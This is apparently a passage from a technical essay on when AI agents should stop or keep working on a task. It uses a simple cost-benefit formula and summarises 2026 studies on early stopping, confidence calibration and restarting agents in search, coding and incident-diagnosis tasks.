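Whether an agent should take another step depends on what the step can change. Let $g$ be the chance that it turns a wrong answer into a right one, $h$ the chance that it does the reverse, $V$ the value of a right answer and $c$ the cost of the step. If only the next step matters, it is worth taking when

$$(g - h)V > c.$$

When an agent has named the order service without looking at the inventory service, $g$ is large and the agent should continue. On an easy factual question, $g$ is close to zero after the first search. On Bamboogle, $h$ seems to exceed $g$ after the third search, so further searches would do harm even if they used no resources. In a doomed run, $g$ stays near zero however many steps the agent takes.

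A doomed run is hard to recognize while it is still in progress. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, each working as a single agent, on a box-pushing puzzle, web searches, software bugs and a simulated warehouse. The study first recorded complete runs, then showed each model its own run up to a given turn and asked how much more the model would need to spend. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible.

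Stopping at the first "impossible" would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model. It would also have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some runs succeeded after that point. The savings were largest on the warehouse and software tasks and close to zero on web searches, which usually ended before a model recognized a failure.

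Models also tended to recognize failure late. In runs that eventually failed, they still rated the task as possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the tokens. The same overconfidence can make a model continue a doomed task because it seems nearly done, or stop early because it mistakes a symptom for the cause.

Suppose 40 of 100 runs would fail, and stopping early saves half the cost of those 40 but loses three successes. If a run costs $C$ and a success is worth $V$, stopping early is worthwhile when $20C > 3V$, or when a run costs more than 15% of the value of a success. That is unlikely for an agent that spends a few dollars on a serious outage, but much more likely for one that spends real money as it works or runs thousands of low-value tasks.

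The evidence for stopping during research tasks is weaker. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked five models, again running as single agents, for their confidence at every step of difficult research questions. They measured how well confidence separated successes from failures using the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The average AUROC was 0.85 at the end of a run but no more than 0.60 at the halfway point.

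Research agents often change direction. On BrowseComp, 87% of runs contained at least one explicit change of direction, and the average was 8.5 per run. So low confidence halfway through a run may reflect a lead that the agent is about to drop. About a third of the runs with confidence below 80% at the halfway point went on to succeed, and ending all such runs there would have lost those successes.

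Restarting the agent after a low-confidence answer worked better than interrupting it during the run to make it reconsider. The restart method let the agent finish, and if its final confidence was below 90%, it started again from the beginning with a warning that the previous answer was probably wrong. With a similar number of steps, restarting was more accurate for both models tested and on all three sets of questions.

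Confidence was more informative early in coding tasks. Halfway through Terminal-Bench tasks, its AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.78 for three models. Li and colleagues suggest this is because commands change files, so a coding agent cannot abandon a bad approach as freely as a search agent can abandon a bad query.

Diagnosis from recorded data resembles research in this respect, because reading a log doesn't change the system. An agent's doubts halfway through an incident are therefore probably a poor reason to end the run. If the agent has low confidence in its final diagnosis, it may be worth starting a new run. This check would miss an agent that confidently mistakes a symptom for the cause.

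An agent that gives up should report that it has not found the cause. In BAGEN, a model that stops early declares the task impossible and does not have to supply an answer. If a diagnostic agent must name a component whenever it stops, ending a run that would fail anyway saves tokens but still sends an engineer to repair the wrong service.
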